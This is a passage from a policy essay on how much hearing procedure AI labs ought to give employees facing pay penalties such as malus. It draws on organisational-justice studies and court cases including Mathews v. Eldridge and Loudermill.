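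Greenberg came closer to an experiment on pay in 1990 by studying a manufacturer that cut wages by 15% for ten weeks at two plants. Managers at one plant explained the reasons at length and expressed regret, while managers at the other gave a brief announcement. Theft rose at both, but considerably more at the plant with the brief announcement, where more workers also resigned. The study covered only a few plants, and nobody was accusing the workers of anything. A full explanation and an expression of regret may matter less to an engineer whom the lab has publicly blamed for an accident.

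Fair procedure can also make people accept decisions they ought to resist. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students who gave their opinion only after a decision had been made rated the process as fairer than students who had no say. A lab could therefore calm its staff with hearings that changed nothing. The share of proposed penalties that the deciding body reduced or rejected might reveal this, but satisfaction surveys would not.

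### The case against full hearings

One objection to elaborate procedure is delay. Schachter filed his lawsuit in May 1998, and the state's supreme court decided it in November 2009. That was a class action with an intervening appeal, and an internal hearing would be far quicker. But a lab that lets an employee's lawyer question every witness could still spend months on a case, taking time from people who would normally be working on the next model.

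Procedure can also deter an organisation from penalizing anyone. In *Vergara v. California* (2014), a Los Angeles judge heard evidence that dismissing an ineffective state-school teacher could take from two to almost ten years and cost $50,000 to $450,000. A school may keep a bad teacher to avoid that time and expense. An appeals court later reversed the ruling that the dismissal laws were unconstitutional, but the problem of cost remained. However, companies have seldom reported using their clawback policies, which suggests that boards avoid penalizing executives even when they don't have to hold an elaborate hearing.

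Early notice gives powerful people time to interfere, which is why Ilya Sutskever kept his 2023 memo from Sam Altman. But if a lab first copies the records and freezes the shares, it can tell an executive about the charge the same day with much less risk of interference.

The objection about secrets is stronger at an AI lab than at most companies. The missing test might concern whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and the evidence might include details of how the model works. The engineer's lawyer would need to understand at least some of this. Federal law protects people who share a trade secret confidentially with a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An engineer defending their own pay might not qualify, so the lab's rules should explicitly allow the engineer to share this information with a lawyer.

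Courts have dealt with more sensitive material than this. In 2009 Britain's House of Lords ruled on the cases of terrorism suspects who were living under restrictions because of secret evidence. It held that the government could keep its sources hidden but had to tell each suspect enough about the allegations to give their lawyers effective instructions. A lab could likewise remove the dangerous details of a test and still tell the engineer what the test measured, when it should have run and why the expert thought it mattered. The manager's messages would rarely need redacting.

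The amount of procedure worth providing depends on the case. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court said that public agencies should weigh what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what the safeguard would cost. That test doesn't bind private companies, but it works reasonably well for pay penalties. If an employee admits skipping a test and the lab proposes to take $5,000, an oral hearing would add little to a written reply. If $1 million is at stake and there is a dispute about what the manager said, questioning the manager could change the result.

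The timing of the hearing can vary too. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Court held that before dismissing certain employees, a public employer must tell them the charge and the evidence and hear their side, but that the full hearing can come afterwards. Malus suits this order because the lab could freeze $1 million of the engineer's shares after a short exchange of letters and cancel them only after the hearing and any appeal. If the engineer won, the lab would release the shares and should make up any fall in their price during the freeze, since the engineer could have sold them.
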